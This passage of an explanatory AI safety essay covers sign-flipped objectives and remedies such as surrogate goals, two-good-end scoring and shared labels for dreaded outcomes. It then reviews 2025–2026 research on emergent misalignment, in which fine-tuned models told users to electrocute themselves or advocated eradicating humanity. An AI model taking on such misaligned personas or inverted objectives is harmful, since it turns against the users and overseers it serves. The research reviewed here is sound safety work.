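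Baumann proposes using W to divert these threats. Alice, who fears death, could come to care even more about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist would then threaten to make the sphere, and carrying out that threat would hurt nobody. For this to work, such spheres must be rare enough not to distract Alice in normal life, and the extortionist must believe that she cares about them. Threatening to make the sphere should also be about as attractive as threatening her life was, so that she does not invite more extortion.

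*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tried this with language models in 101 scenarios. In one example, a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a man's business. The man's AI agent should respond in the same way if the rival instead threatens to burn $100. The most precise methods were fine-tuning (further training on examples) and a three-step procedure in which a model detects a threat to burn money, translates it into the ordinary threat, and answers the translation without seeing the original. Both methods did much better than simple instructions, and the three-step procedure had the fewest side effects on other tasks.

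However, the three-step procedure would not help if the sign were reversed. It changes how the agent responds to threats but not its objective, so an inverted agent would have no decoy to pursue.

### An objective with two good ends

Baumann also quotes the AI safety educator Robert Miles, who asked whether there is an objective that leads to good outcomes when maximised but not to bad ones when minimised. Armstrong's answer was to choose two excellent outcomes, score one at +1 and the other at −1, and score everything else at 0.

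A more practical version takes an ordinary objective with scores from 0 to 1 and multiplies it by X, a trivial feature the system can set to 1 or −1. For the hospital robot, X could be the colour of a lamp.

| Action | Green lamp (X = 1) | Red lamp (X = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Right drug | 1 | −1 |
| Wait | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong drug | 0 | 0 |

A robot hands over the right drug whether it maximises this score, with the lamp on green, or minimises it, with the lamp on red. Handing over the right drug is now a sign-blind property, which is what the designers want.

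Armstrong's answer assumes that the system can bring about the necessary outcomes. If the lamp sticks on red, a correct robot gets its highest available score, 0, by handing over the wrong drug, so a stuck lamp can have the same effect as a reversed sign. The design also fails if the labels are reversed before the scores are scaled. The wrong drug then gets 1 and the right drug 0, so both the maximiser and the minimiser would hand over the wrong drug.

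### Leaving out what people dread most

Yudkowsky prefers to build a system for limited tasks and never try to give it all of V. The system would avoid side effects in general, for example through an impact penalty, except those its operators had approved. If the sign of its objective flipped, it could still do enormous damage, but it would lack the information to work out which outcomes are worse than death.

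For task systems that learn from examples labelled by people, Yudkowsky suggests giving death and everything worse the same "bad" label. The objective then assigns all these outcomes the same value, so a system that maximises its negation gains nothing by choosing torment over death. It would probably choose whichever took fewer resources, and killing people usually takes fewer than keeping them alive to suffer.

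A full ranking of ten outcomes takes log₂(10!) = 21.8 bits. If the worst four share a label, the ranking takes log₂(10!/4!) = 17.2 bits. An inverted system would need the missing 4.6 bits to rank those four.

Making the scores smaller, for example by dividing V by 1,000, does not change which outcome is worst, so an inverted system would still aim for that outcome unless others tied with it for the lowest score. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a list of design principles from a work of fiction, includes Yudkowsky's principle and also recommends keeping all scores between 0 and 1. Bounded scores can stop a system from treating one strange possibility as more important than everything else, but the bound alone does not remove an inverted system's target.

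Another way to create ties is to count only happiness. An essay on near misses in AI alignment, from the website Reducing Suffering, points out that this objective is lowest when there is no happiness, so an empty universe scores as low as a tormented one. The essay also considers a different mistake, in which a machine misunderstands "happy" and creates vast numbers of mentally ill minds. Counting only suffering would be safer in that case, because the machine would have no reason to create the minds.

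### What the system gives up

The main drawback of Yudkowsky's remedy is that an early system could not learn human values in general, because a system with enough information to work out all of V could also find V's minimum. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* doubts that anyone can learn what people value without learning as much about what they don't. For example, to find out whether somebody values being free from pain, a system has to compare that state with being in pain. Shared labels partly answer this objection, because they allow comparisons between good and bad outcomes and leave out only comparisons among the worst outcomes.

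Another reader objects that a system with shared labels will be indifferent between death and something worse. Suppose a hospital system must choose between two treatments. Treatment A gives a 90% chance of recovery and a 10% chance of lasting agony. Treatment B gives an 88% chance of recovery and a 12% chance of death. People score recovery at 10, death at −100 and lasting agony at −1,000.

| Labels | Treatment A | Treatment B | Choice |
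|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91 | 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 100 = −3.2 | B |
| Shared, both at −100 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 | 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 100 = −3.2 | A |

By the real scores, the shared label leaves the patient 87.8 points worse off. If the sign flips, the same label can improve the outcome by 900 points, because it makes the system kill a patient instead of causing lasting agony. The shared label is therefore worth using only if an inversion is at least about a tenth as likely as a choice of this kind. Such choices are fairly common in a hospital, so the label isn't worth using there. A system that designs machine parts will almost never face them, so the label does almost no harm. This supports Yudkowsky's advice to combine shared labels with limited tasks.

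### How likely a full inversion is

OpenAI's GPT-2 sign error led people to debate in 2020 whether something similar could happen to a very powerful system. Sceptics argued that it could happen only if the objective otherwise described human values accurately, the optimiser worked, and nobody noticed the error in time.

They also argued that most sign errors would leave a system broken or indifferent to people rather than invert its values. For example, developers often give a learning system a bonus for trying new strategies. If the bonus has the wrong sign, the system avoids anything new and may never learn much. If a website that ranks comments by votes reverses the order, the worst comments come first. If it instead counts each upvote as a downvote, which is closer to most sign errors, the top comments may be ones that nobody has voted on.

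One sceptic put the chance of disaster at under one in a million if a system with no initial knowledge trained on the negated objective, because the system would probably fail to learn or people would turn it off. Another participant first put the chance for the whole scenario at around 1 in 3,000, then lowered that estimate to about 1 in 30,000, but still thought this far too high for such a bad outcome.

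The main remaining worry was an error after deployment, since many systems keep learning while in use. If a programmer changes a yes-or-no field in a database so that "yes" now means "bad", but does not update the programs that read it, a system that learns from that field will start working against its original target, even though it passed every test before release. Error-correcting memory protects against errors caused by cosmic rays, but it would not detect this one because the data are what the programmer meant to store. The sceptics' point about failing to learn does not help either, because the system is already capable when its target changes.

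### Whether language models are close to their inverses

Language models learn from their training text what people dread, and developers cannot easily leave that information out, so it is important to know how small a change would make a helpful model harmful.

The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves and advocating the eradication of humanity. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley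 and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

A model that competently pursued a negated objective would give bad answers nearly every time and get worse at everything its developers had trained it to do well, but this is not what happens. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on topics outside the training data. A score of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. The table shows average scores for four of the models. The last column covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

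| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Hallucination | Dangerous content | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.730 | 0.643 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.406 | 0.275 | 0.080 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Gemma-4-31B became more deceptive but otherwise hardly changed. Some of Ministral's high scores may be due to lost ability, since it also scored 6.7 points lower on capability tests. Qwen3.8-27B may have avoided the effect because the fine-tuning method was applied to fewer of its parts.

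A reversed sign would also affect every topic, whereas Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the harm from fine-tuning fades with distance from the training data. They compared the original model's internal activity on each test question with its activity on the training examples. The less similar the activity was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the training examples in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

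Other researchers attribute the effect to personas, the characters a model can imitate. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that a pattern of internal activity for a "toxic persona" controls the behaviour most strongly. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar patterns to web text about villains and domination. Strengthening a single pattern in an aligned model caused as many as 62% of its answers to be misaligned. Nadaf blocked a group of persona patterns during fine-tuning, which cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero but also kept the model from learning the narrow task.

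Li and colleagues dispute this explanation. When they told models to act as an evil character, the models did not become less harmful as questions moved away from the training data. They also extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, which made the second model more misaligned. That would be surprising if both models had acquired the same persona.

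The persona results support part of Yudkowsky's worry, because they suggest that a fairly small internal change can make a helpful model harmful. But a villain has its own aims, such as power or revenge, and does not try to minimise everything people value. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a more direct test of negation. The researchers found patterns that weakened during harmful fine-tuning, and strengthening some of them made misaligned models behave well again. Yet pushing many of the same patterns in the opposite direction did little to make the original model misaligned, so bad behaviour is not simply the reverse of helpfulness.

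It is also unclear how easily the change can be undone. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. In similar experiments, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes much of the apparently rapid recovery to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

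Reversing a reward model may take a smaller change than reversing the language model it trains. A reward model produces a single number, so one minus sign reverses its whole ranking, and *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* found that 1,000 harmful examples could have much the same effect. A language model's answers can't be reversed by negating one number, so there are more ways for training to change some of its behaviour without reversing all of it.
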